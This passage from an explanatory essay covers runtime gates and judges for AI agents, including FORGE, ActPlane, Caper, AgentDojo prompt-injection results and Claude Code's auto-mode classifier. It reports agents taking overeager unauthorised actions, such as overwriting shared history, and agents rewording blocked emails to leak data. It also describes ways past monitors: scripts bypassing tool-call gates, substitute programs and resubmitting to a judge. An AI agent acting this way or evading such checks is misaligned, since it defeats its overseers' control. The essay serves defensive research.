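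A confirmation with an expiry time is a useful compromise. If the hotel commits to holding the room until six, the record "confirmed until 18:00" supports the conclusion that the family has a room at four. When the Airlock pays the fee, it must also check that six o'clock hasn't passed, allowing for any delay since it last read the clock. The conclusion also depends on the hotel keeping its commitment, which the Airlock can't establish by authenticating the confirmation, because authentication only shows who sent it.

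The travel budget shows how both conditions can hold. Before the Airlock asks the payment provider to authorise a payment, it reserves the full amount in a ledger. The authorisation could be a single-use card or, in an example that Ciliberto and colleagues take from Google's work on agent payments, a mandate with a maximum amount. Partway through the trip's bookings, the figures might be:

| Night | Reserved in the ledger | Limit issued by the provider | Charged so far |
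|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 870 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 500 | Not yet issued | 0 |
| Total | 1,900 | 1,400 | 1,370 |

Fidelity here means that in every row the charge does not exceed the issued limit, and the issued limit does not exceed the reservation. Adequacy follows from adding up the rows. If the reservations total at most 2,000 euros, so do the charges, including any that arrive after the contract has closed.

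The order of the steps matters. If the Airlock recorded spending only when receipts arrived, the ledger would show 1,370 euros, and the agent could prove that another booking for 600 euros was within budget. Total charges could then reach 2,500 euros.

The ledger relies on the provider never charging more than the limit it issued. The Airlock can't prove this, so the parties must either get evidence that the provider enforces its limits or accept the risk. If the provider allows charges slightly above the limit, the Airlock can reserve the extra amount as well.

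### Four forms of a manager's approval

Clause (e) lets the office assistant act only on requests the manager approved. Suppose Alder has sent an invoice for 1,200 euros, and the gate receives the approval in one of four forms.

| Form of approval | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted in an email | Somebody wrote that the manager approved | Whether the manager did |
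| Relayed by another agent | That agent reported an approval | Whether the agent was mistaken or deceived |
| Logged in an approval system | Somebody using the manager's account approved request 318 at 10:04 | Whether the request has changed since, and who was at the keyboard |
| Signed for one payee and amount | Somebody with the manager's signing key approved 1,200 euros for Alder | Whether the manager still had sole control of the key, and understood the request |

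The email is the weakest evidence of approval because anyone who can write to the assistant can produce it, and so can the assistant itself. An approval relayed by another agent may be no better. If the firm authenticates messages between its agents, the gate can identify which agent sent the message, but that agent may have taken the approval from a forged email.

The approval system is a large improvement if the assistant can't write to it. But the log refers to a request by number, so if someone edits request 318 after 10:04, the entry remains true but now appears to record approval of something the manager never saw. Alglave and Cousot's passport application had the same problem, since the "ready" record described an earlier draft. The system can prevent this by storing a copy of what the manager approved, or by cancelling the approval whenever the request changes.

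A digital signature ties the approval to its content. The manager's device computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a single digit of the message changes, the check fails. The gate can then compare the signed payee and amount with the payment the assistant proposes.

The firm still has to decide what the message should include. If the message gives Alder's name but not the account number, a fraudster who gets into the supplier database can redirect the money and the signature will still be valid. The message also needs a unique number, which the gate marks as used so that the assistant can't use the same approval twice. An expiry date stops an approval given in March from working in October.

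Even a complete signature records only a past event. If a manager signs a payment approval at 10:04 and changes her mind at 10:30, the signature still shows that she signed, but not that she has since changed her mind. If the firm wants her to be able to withdraw an approval, the gate has to check a current list of withdrawals before it allows the payment.

The signature also can't show that she understood what she signed. She might have approved forty invoices in two minutes, or her screen might have displayed "Alder, 1,200 euros" but not that the account number had changed the day before. The firm can have the screen highlight such changes and record that it did, but that record wouldn't show that she read them.

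The gate's clause should therefore read "pay only with an unused, signed approval for this account and amount", because the gate can enforce that exactly. The firm then has to judge whether the signature gives it enough protection. It probably does for a routine invoice, but it would be sensible to add a second signature or a phone call for a payment that could bankrupt the firm.

### Tracing what an action depends on

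When several agents pass messages to each other, an approval can be genuine but belong to a different task. To check this, a gate needs an action's provenance, meaning the earlier messages and results that may have influenced it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that records provenance as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, with an arrow to any later event that may depend on it.

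Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside supplier, then a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the firm. FORGE marks the document as untrusted and the file as secret, and passes each mark to anything that depends on them. The email depends on both, so a rule against sending secrets under untrusted influence blocks it. The rule would allow the same email if it depended only on public documents.

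Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a language model's input influenced its output. FORGE therefore treats everything the model writes as dependent on all the messages it was given. The false dependencies this adds can make FORGE block harmless actions, but a missing dependency could hide a dangerous influence.

Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on agents that look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An agent may request a label only if it is working for a user with the right role and has obtained approval in the same session. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests. In 15 runs with it, FORGE blocked 40 attempts and let no unauthorised request through. The agents answered the medical question correctly in all 30 runs. With FORGE, the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, mainly because blocked agents had to register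 for approval and try again.

The rule checks that the registration tool has returned a confirmation. The confirmation shows that the agent followed the procedure, but not that anyone considered whether the agent needed the data.

A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in documents and messages to divert an agent from its task. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In all four set-ups below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

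| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the permitted tools beforehand | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, rules from an earlier system called FIDES | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The FIDES rules block any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, which explains why so few tasks succeeded. The provenance rules instead check, for each action, whether the user requested its effect and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. With these rules, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks with about the same protection.

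Compared with the repeated request alone, the provenance rules lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about 21 percentage points. Selecting the tools beforehand lowered it by about 10 points but let through more than three times as many attacks as the provenance rules. A firm would probably prefer the provenance rules for an agent that moves money, but might not for one that books meeting rooms.

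FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate and the facts in the graph are correct. The first condition fails if the agent's code opens a network connection directly instead of using the tools and web libraries that FORGE monitors. The second is close to what Ciliberto and colleagues call fidelity.

### Where to observe an action

A firm can record an agent's action at the tool call, in the operating system, or at the outside service that carries out the action. The three records of a payment to Alder would differ.

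| Place of observation | What the record can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The payee and amount that the assistant proposed | A payment made by a script |
| Operating system | Which program ran, which files it read and that it connected to the bank | The amount, if the message to the bank is encrypted |
| The bank | The money that moved, whichever program sent the order | Why the firm paid |

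Controls that look only at tool calls often miss what scripts do, which is how Li and colleagues' gate missed a skipped check. Zheng and colleagues, who also surveyed instruction files, designed ActPlane to close this gap. It runs inside the operating system's kernel, which every program has to go through to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

ActPlane attaches labels to programs and files, and the labels spread as data moves. A program that reads a file of passwords receives that file's label, and a rule can then stop the program from connecting to an outside address. ActPlane can also enforce the order of events, such as by stopping an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit, even if the commit command is inside a script.

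In one test, Zheng and colleagues used 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, a language model wrote two work sessions that followed it and three that broke it. One of the three broke the rule directly, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. An agent then continued from each session for up to five steps. A violation counted as resolved if the system detected it and the agent then complied.

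| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Permitted sessions wrongly disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model checks each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, with labels on tool data | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three systems that monitor tool calls, and 3.2 times as many as its own version without explanations.

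The version of ActPlane without explanations detected 75% of the violations, and the full version detected 77%. But agents complied after fewer than a third of the detections without explanations, compared with 98% when ActPlane told them which rule they had broken and how to comply. Much of the full version's improvement therefore comes from the explanations. Its advantage over the tool-call systems comes mainly from indirect violations, which by design made up two-thirds of the 114 violations. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, so this advantage would be smaller for agents that rarely use scripts.

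The second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that could be completed only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of those cases (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it.

For each task, a language model wrote the rules from the task description before the agent started. Since the descriptions included the request for the unsafe action, they often named the files or commands to restrict. This method would probably do worse against a harmful instruction that first appears in an email halfway through a task.

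Zheng and colleagues sort the 28 failures into three groups: harm in chat messages, harm in the text of files (which ActPlane doesn't inspect), and harm in an external service, such as when the agent changed a database. ActPlane can also miss a forbidden action if the agent performs it with a different program. For example, a rule that names "git" doesn't apply to a home-made substitute, though ActPlane can still detect the substitute's network connections.

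To check or limit what happens in an outside service, the firm needs that service's own records or limits. If the bank refuses to pay any payee more than 2,000 euros a day, clause (a) holds even for a payment order that a script sends by bypassing the gate. But the bank can't help with clause (c), because no payment record shows whether the goods arrived. A record of their arrival has to come from the loading dock, and even a scanner there establishes only that someone scanned a label, not that the chairs were in the crate.

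## Conditions that only a fallible judge can assess

Clause (d) forbids the office assistant from sending personal data to unapproved recipients. The gate can read every word of an email, but no formula can identify which words are personal data. "Mr Berg is off again until his back is better" contains no number or address that a program could search for, yet it reveals something about an employee's health. The gate therefore has to rely on a judge, which will sometimes be wrong.

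### Miss rate, false-block rate and the frontier

A judge's miss rate is the share of violations it lets through. Its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops. These are shares of different groups, which matters a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 emails to unapproved recipients, and 1% of them contain personal data. With a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-block rate, the result is:

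| | Violations | Permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 990 |
| Sent | 5 | 8,910 |

The judge catches 95% of the violations, but only 95 of the 1,085 emails it blocks (9%) are violations. A clerk who checked the blocked emails would read about ten harmless ones for every real leak.

Most judges give a score, and the gate blocks whatever reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false blocks. Suppose the judge gives each email one of three labels:

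| Label | Share of violations | Share of permitted emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Personal" | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| "Unclear" | 15% | 8% | 1.9 |
| "Clean" | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

If the gate blocks only "personal" emails, it has a 20% miss rate and a 2% false-block rate. If it also blocks "unclear" ones, the rates are 5% and 10%. If it blocks the "personal" emails and a random half of the "unclear" ones, the rates are 12.5% and 6%.

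The frontier is the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. The gate stays on it by first blocking emails whose label has the highest ratio, because that catches the most violations for each permitted email it stops. A gate that blocked "clean" emails while letting "unclear" ones through could catch as many violations with fewer false blocks by blocking some of the "unclear" emails instead of some of the "clean" ones. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Ray applies it to gates and points out that no combination of judges or extra software can beat the frontier using the same information.

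The firm still has to choose a point on the frontier. In the example, blocking the "unclear" emails catches 15 more violations and stops 792 more permitted emails, or about 53 for each violation. That is worthwhile only if a leak does more than about 53 times as much harm as a wrongly stopped email.

Even a low miss rate per email can make a miss likely over a long task. If a judge misses 5% of violations, its mistakes are independent, and an agent takes 20 violating steps, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.26% per step. The 64% falls to about 1% if each step has only a 1% chance of being a violation. It also falls if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes, since a judge that always gives the same text the same score is no more likely to miss 20 copies of an email than one.

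### When more information helps

New information can improve the available trade-off between missed violations and false blocks. Suppose the gate can also check whether an email contains text copied from the customer file. If all the violations labelled "unclear" contain such text, but only one in eight of the permitted emails with that label do, the gate can block only the "unclear" emails that contain it. This cuts false blocks from 10% to 3% and keeps the miss rate at 5%. Knowing the weekday would probably change nothing. Ray explains that the best rule with extra information is never worse than the best rule without it, but is better only if the information allows better decisions at the chosen miss rate.

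Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the standard command, but what that command deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes only the build files, and in another it also deletes the source code and its history. A judge that reads only the command gets the same input in both projects, so it must be wrong in one of them.

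The Caper system runs an agent's command before deciding whether to keep its changes. It saves the state of the agent's sandbox, cuts off the network, runs the command and gives a language model a short report on details such as which files changed and whether the command read any passwords. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden in a tool. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35% to 94% for six existing systems, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Judges that relied on text tended to block both a dangerous task and its safe twin. Giving the judge a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while showing it the real effects reduced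 both. The method works only for actions that the software can undo, so it can't try out an email or a bank payment.

A judge may also fail to use the information it has. Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from an untrusted tool result. A judge that saw only the calls could do no better than guess which was unauthorised. When Ray supplied the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs, and one with half a billion did so in none.

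### Calibrating the threshold

A firm that wants to miss at most 5% of violations can set its threshold by conformal calibration, which comes with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Collect *n* emails that are known violations, and have the judge score each one.
2. Multiply *n* + 1 by the target miss rate, and round down to get *k*.
3. Block every email that scores at least as high as the *k*-th lowest of those scores. If *k* is zero, block everything.

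With 99 violations and a 5% target, *k* is 5. If the next violation is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it takes one of the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. This holds regardless of the judge's accuracy, but a useless judge can meet the target only by blocking nearly everything.

The guarantee assumes that the violations used for calibration and those that later reach the gate are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would leave the probabilities unchanged. A firm that calibrates on leaked home addresses has no guarantee once the assistant starts handling medical letters. Tampering with the text a judge reads can also raise its miss rate well above the calibrated figure. The 5% is an average over all the calibration samples the firm might have collected, so an unlucky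 sample can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate.

A judge's miss rate is also an average over kinds of violation. Suppose nine in ten bad payments have the wrong amount, and the judge catches all of them, while one in ten goes to the wrong account, and the judge misses half of those. The overall miss rate is 5%, but a thief who changes account numbers succeeds half the time. To address this, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates separately for each role that a field plays in a tool call, such as the account or the amount. If conditions change and the thresholds stay fixed, the paper reports only observed error rates and claims no guarantee.

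For a task with several steps, Ray divides the target by the number of steps. A 5% target over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step, and the method then blocks everything unless the firm has at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division but requires a sample of past tasks that resemble future ones.

Some judges answer only yes or no, so they have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a search over the judge's written instructions instead. The search looks for instructions that keep the judge's miss rate certifiably below the limit while allowing it to let through as many harmless requests as possible.

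### How blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, of which 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were attackers' goals. When the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, calibration made every judge block everything. That result doesn't measure the judges' quality, because each calibration used only half of the attacks, 17 or 18, and the method needs at least 19 to meet a 5% target without blocking everything. With a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. The small sample probably contributed to the 78% figure, because with so few attacks the threshold has to be the lowest score among them, which is stricter than the target requires. The judges also received the instructions without the surrounding conversation, so they often couldn't identify who had given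 them.

Ray then put judges in front of a working agent and ran 949 simulated tasks under each set-up, with attackers' instructions hidden in what the agent read.

| Set-up | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient gate | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict gate | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. No attack succeeded in the 560 office tasks even without a gate, yet the strict gate cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's smaller effect on attacks could be due to chance.

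Results like these can't be predicted from a judge's scores on recorded actions, because the agent reacts to being blocked. Suppose two assistants each propose an email that contains a customer's diagnosis, and the gate blocks it. One assistant then asks the manager what to do. The other removes the customer's name and tries again, but leaves enough detail for the recipient to identify the customer. Without a gate, both would have sent the first email and stopped, so recordings made without a gate would look the same. But the first assistant needs to be blocked once and the second twice. Ray proves that no method that uses only such recordings and the judge's scores can always determine how much blocking is needed.

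In a repeat of 389 of the tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with the strict gate. Ray takes the five as proof that blocking pushed the agent into new attacks. Some of the five may be due to chance, since the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs on the same tasks. The argument about the two assistants does not depend on whether Ray is right about this.

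Ray's work is a preprint, and the agent and judges in these tests were small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks without a gate, so its results are a poor guide to the rates a firm would see today. But any agent that responds to a block can behave differently afterwards, so a firm has to test the agent and the gate together.

### Stronger judges

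In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer judges on whether an action was authorised. In each scenario, the action stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is authorised under an active delegation but not after somebody has revoked the delegation. A judge that always allows or always blocks is therefore wrong half the time. Two of the judges, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, were right on all 160 test inputs.

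A second test used 1,215 requests from public access-control policies.

| Judge | Forbidden requests allowed, of 448 | Lawful requests denied, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 181 |

Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer prevented the only wrong approval but led to another 171 lawful requests being rejected. Letting either of two judges block an action usually reduces wrong approvals and increases wrong rejections. If each judge has a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-block rate, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.25% of the actions they should block and wrongly block 19% of those they should allow. If they always make the same mistakes, adding the second judge changes neither rate.

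These results show that a good model can apply permission rules when all the evidence is in front of it. They are less informative about clause (d). The correct answers in the second test came from programs that evaluate such policies exactly. A firm with rules of that kind should run the program instead of using a judge, but no such program exists for personal data.

Jing and colleagues also found that a gate can look strict because its judge is broken. They asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give its findings and evidence in a set format. In repeated runs, between 117 and 124 of its 160 answers didn't fit the format, and the gate blocked the action each time. In an earlier run with the same problem, the gate let through no forbidden actions, but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. When software forced the model to use the format, the gate let through 71 lawful actions and still blocked every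 forbidden one. The two set-ups would have scored the same if only blocked violations were counted.

### The permission classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command. In "auto mode", a language model classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for this classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reconsiders only what the first flagged, and reasons before it answers.

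| | Permitted calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is a dangerous step that the agent takes to be helpful, without the user's authorisation. Both stages receive the same information, so the two rows directly show the trade-off between false blocks and misses. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

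In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a code change, which doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. The hard part was judging whether a person had approved the particular action, which is the fact clause (e) depends on.

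The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's explanations. It removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Putting both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Extra text can't make an optimal decision rule worse, but the classifier isn't optimal. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

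Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human judges with auto mode, which became the default for most subscribers in August. In a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each received one approval request in which the researchers had replaced the command with a clearly dangerous one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been careless because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Still, real users approve 97% of requests, so a person who has to answer hundreds of them is probably a weak judge. The comparison doesn't report how often safe commands were blocked in these sessions, so it covers only half of the trade-off.

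An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse figures using tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. Some of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows certain steps, such as edits to files inside the project, without consulting it. Among the types of action that do go to the classifier, auto mode still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones.

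| Violations tested | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not given |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | Not given |
| Real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Actions under unclear permission | 81% | 20% |

The versions of auto mode differ somewhat, but most of the spread in miss rates probably comes from differences in the violations tested. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real use. A miss rate depends on both the judge and the violations it is tested on, which is also why the conformal guarantee depends on the calibration sample. A firm that wants to know how often a judge would miss personal data in its emails has to test the judge on those emails.

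### Many criteria and combined probabilities

The firm could replace the question of whether an email contains personal data with narrower ones, such as whether it mentions someone's health or gives a home address. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for long lists of such questions. The model processes the text once and then answers each question separately with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". On one high-end graphics processor, it checked 1,000 questions against a text of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in under two seconds.

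Asking the judge about each rule separately shows which rule an action broke, but it gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If an email must pass 100 questions, each with an independent 1% false-block rate, the judge will block about 63% of permitted emails. The firm therefore needs either very low error rates on each question or a second, more careful judge to review whatever the first one flags.

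Pitis and colleagues limit the method to questions that a human auditor could answer from the trace alone, so the model can't help with clause (c). "Not applicable" can mean that the question doesn't apply, in which case the gate can ignore it, or that it applies but the trace doesn't contain the answer, in which case a person should probably look. The model's training labels are also fallible. In a blind check of 69 items, they agreed with the majority of human reviewers 88% of the time.

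When a rule depends on several uncertain facts, the gate can lose information by turning each into a yes or no too early. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an outside service a text based on two messages. The rule forbids this if either message refers to a certain confidential client. A classifier estimates the probability of such a reference at 0.45 for the first message and 0.25 for the second. If the gate applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately, it treats both as harmless and allows the call.

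The probability that at least one message refers to the client is higher, but how much higher depends on how the two are related:

- If the second refers to the client only when the first does, it is 0.45.
- If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59.
- If they never both refer to the client, it is 0.70.

If the firm has no evidence about the relationship, Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the risk that holds whatever the relationship is. Here the limit is 0.70, so a gate that blocks at 0.5 would stop the call. The limit is cautious, because the true figure could be as low as 0.45. Exact calculation becomes impractical for long traces, so they use a faster approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it.

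The limit is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. The firm estimates those rates by testing each tool on examples with known answers and allowing for the size of the sample. If a program for removing names makes no mistakes in 100 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change these rates, and leave it to others to check this assumption.

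### Naming the judge in advance

The parties can also avoid arguing about the fact by agreeing in advance whose verdict counts. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract, the condition is a high enough rating from a model both sides chose, so nobody has to prove that a hotel is good. The firm could rewrite clause (d) similarly, as "send an email to an unapproved recipient only if the appointed judge has passed it".

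The gate's signal is then the judge's verdict, and the same-signal test shows what the rewriting achieves.

| Personal data in the email? | Verdict | "Send no personal data" | "Send only what the judge passes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pass | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Pass | Block | Allow |
| No | Fail | Allow | Block |
| Yes | Fail | Block | Block |

The original clause fails the test because emails with the same verdict need different decisions. The new clause passes, and the gate can enforce it without error. Ray's enforceability theorem covers rules of this kind, since it takes the answers to such questions as given. But the two clauses differ in the second and third rows. In the second, the assistant complies fully with the new clause and still sends a customer's personal data to a stranger. In the third, the new clause stops a harmless email.

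For the verdict to be verifiable, the clause has to specify the judge's model and version, its instructions, the text it sees and what happens when its answer is unusable. The clause also has to limit the number of attempts. If a judge's answers vary at random and it misses 5% of violations, an agent that can submit the same prohibited email 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting it passed. In the travel contract, the first rating of a hotel stays on record, so asking again is pointless. Repeated attempts are harder to prevent with emails, because the agent can change a word and submit the result as a new email. The firm could allow a fixed number of submissions per recipient each day and have a person review the rest.

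Appointing a judge works well when the parties mainly need a settled answer. A family and a travel agency may both prefer an imperfect hotel rating to a dispute about taste, and each can look at the judge's past ratings before agreeing. Appointing a judge works less well for clause (d), because the customer whose details are in the email has the most to lose and never agreed to the judge. The verdict can settle whether the assistant followed its instructions, but it can't bind the customer or settle whether the firm broke the law. To find out whether it did, the firm still needs to know the judge's miss rate and what was in the emails the judge let through.

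## Reports and audits for facts that no record settles

An appointed judge decides cases one at a time. The firm might prefer a text precise enough that nobody has to judge, but clause (f) shows how hard such a text is to write. The purchasing manager can usually recognise a good choice of supplier once she has the quotes, but she would struggle to write down beforehand what makes it good. This may be partly because a text is finite and the situations it has to cover may not be.

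### What a finite text can describe

*Incomplete written contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1994) treats a contract as an algorithm that takes a description of the state of the world and computes an outcome, such as a price. One might expect this alone to leave gaps, because most conceivable agreements have no text. All finite texts can in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many conceivable agreements to number this way.

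Anderlini and Felli found that restricting contracts to algorithms isn't enough to make them incomplete, and *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) explains why. If the parties can work out what an agreement is worth to them on average, some contract with finitely many steps comes as close to that agreement as they like. Suppose the fair discount for late goods rises with the delay, from nothing to 1,000 euros, along a curve that no formula fits. The contract can divide the delays into ten bands, with boundaries where the curve crosses 100 euros, 200 euros and so on, and set one discount for each band, at 50 euros, 150 euros and so on. The discount is then never more than 50 euros off, or 5 euros with a hundred bands. The argument assumes that a small error in the outcome does little harm.

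Gaps do appear when Anderlini and Felli add a similar restriction on how the parties *choose* their contract, requiring them to follow a step-by-step procedure. A nearly perfect contract may exist, but there may be no such procedure that finds it. The best contract the parties can choose then leaves things out.

Al-Najjar and colleagues looked for events that no finite text captures even roughly. One of their examples is academic tenure. A complete rule for granting it would save a great deal of committee work, but they know of no research department in the United States that has written one, although committees recognise a deserving candidate when they see one. In their model, a state of the world is an endless list of yes-or-no features, and a contract can mention only finitely many of them. They construct an event *Z*, with a probability μ(*Z*) between 0 and 1, such that

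μ(*Z* | *A*) = μ(*Z*) for every event *A* that a finite text can describe.

Learning that *A* happened never changes the odds of *Z*. If two people want to insure each other against *Z*, the best finite contract includes no payments, even though both know how likely *Z* is and would recognise it if it happened.

Coin tosses give a rough idea of how this is possible. Toss fifty coins, and let *Z* be the event that the number of heads is odd. For someone who has seen any 49 of the coins, the chance of *Z* is still one half. But a text that mentions all fifty coins determines whether *Z* occurred, so this *Z* is only tedious to describe. To rule out such a text, Al-Najjar and colleagues need an unusual kind of probability, in which the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has probability zero, but together they have probability one. They prove that no model with ordinary probabilities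 gives their result. Under ordinary probabilities, a longer list of features can always get closer to describing the event, so the trouble with clause (f) is more likely to be the length of the list than a strict impossibility.

### Reports in place of descriptions

Following his earlier work with Tirole, Maskin (2002) shows in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that if the parties can foresee the probabilities of their own gains and losses, they are no worse off for being unable to describe the physical states. They can write the contract in terms of what a good is worth and what it costs, and report those figures once they know them.

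In Maskin's example, the seller's research raises the value *v* of a good to the buyer, and the buyer's investment lowers the seller's production cost *c*. Both parties learn *v* and *c*, but a court can't verify either. The contract sets the price at the reported value plus the reported cost plus a constant. If the reports are true, a seller who raises the value by 4 receives 4 more and a buyer who lowers the cost by 3 pays 3 less, so each gets the full benefit of its own investment. But the buyer would like to understate the value and the seller would like to overstate the cost, so the contract must also give them a reason to report truthfully.

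Moore and Repullo worked out how to do this in 1988. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains Moore and Repullo's mechanism with a small example from Hart and Moore. A good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, and the buyer is supposed to pay what it is worth.

1. The buyer reports "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer pays 14 and the procedure ends.
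2. After "low", the seller can accept 10 or challenge the report.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer accepts this offer, the third party passes the fine on to the seller. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who keeps the good.

| After a challenge | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
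|---|---|---|
| Buyer's result from accepting | 14 − 6 − 9 = −1 | 10 − 6 − 9 = −5 |
| Buyer's result from refusing | 7 − 9 = −2 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Buyer's better choice | Accept | Refuse |
| Seller's result | 6 + 9 = 15 | 5 − 9 = −4 |

The buyer has already lost the fine when the offer comes, so his choice depends only on what the good is worth to him. A seller who challenges a false "low" gets 15 instead of 10, and one who challenges a true "low" loses 4. The buyer can therefore expect a challenge if he lies, which would leave him with −1 instead of the 0 he gets by telling the truth. If both sides reason like this, the buyer reports honestly and nobody pays a fine. As in Tirole's example of the research unit, the court needs only a record of what the parties did and doesn't have to value the good.

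### Renegotiation and small errors

The seller's fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider. If it went to the buyer, he would refuse the offer just to collect it. But just before the seller pays, both parties would rather cancel the fine and split the money, so a buyer who expects a share still has a reason to make a justified challenge fail. In 1999, Segal and, separately, Hart and Moore described settings with so many possible states that a mechanism of this kind does no better than no contract if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate.

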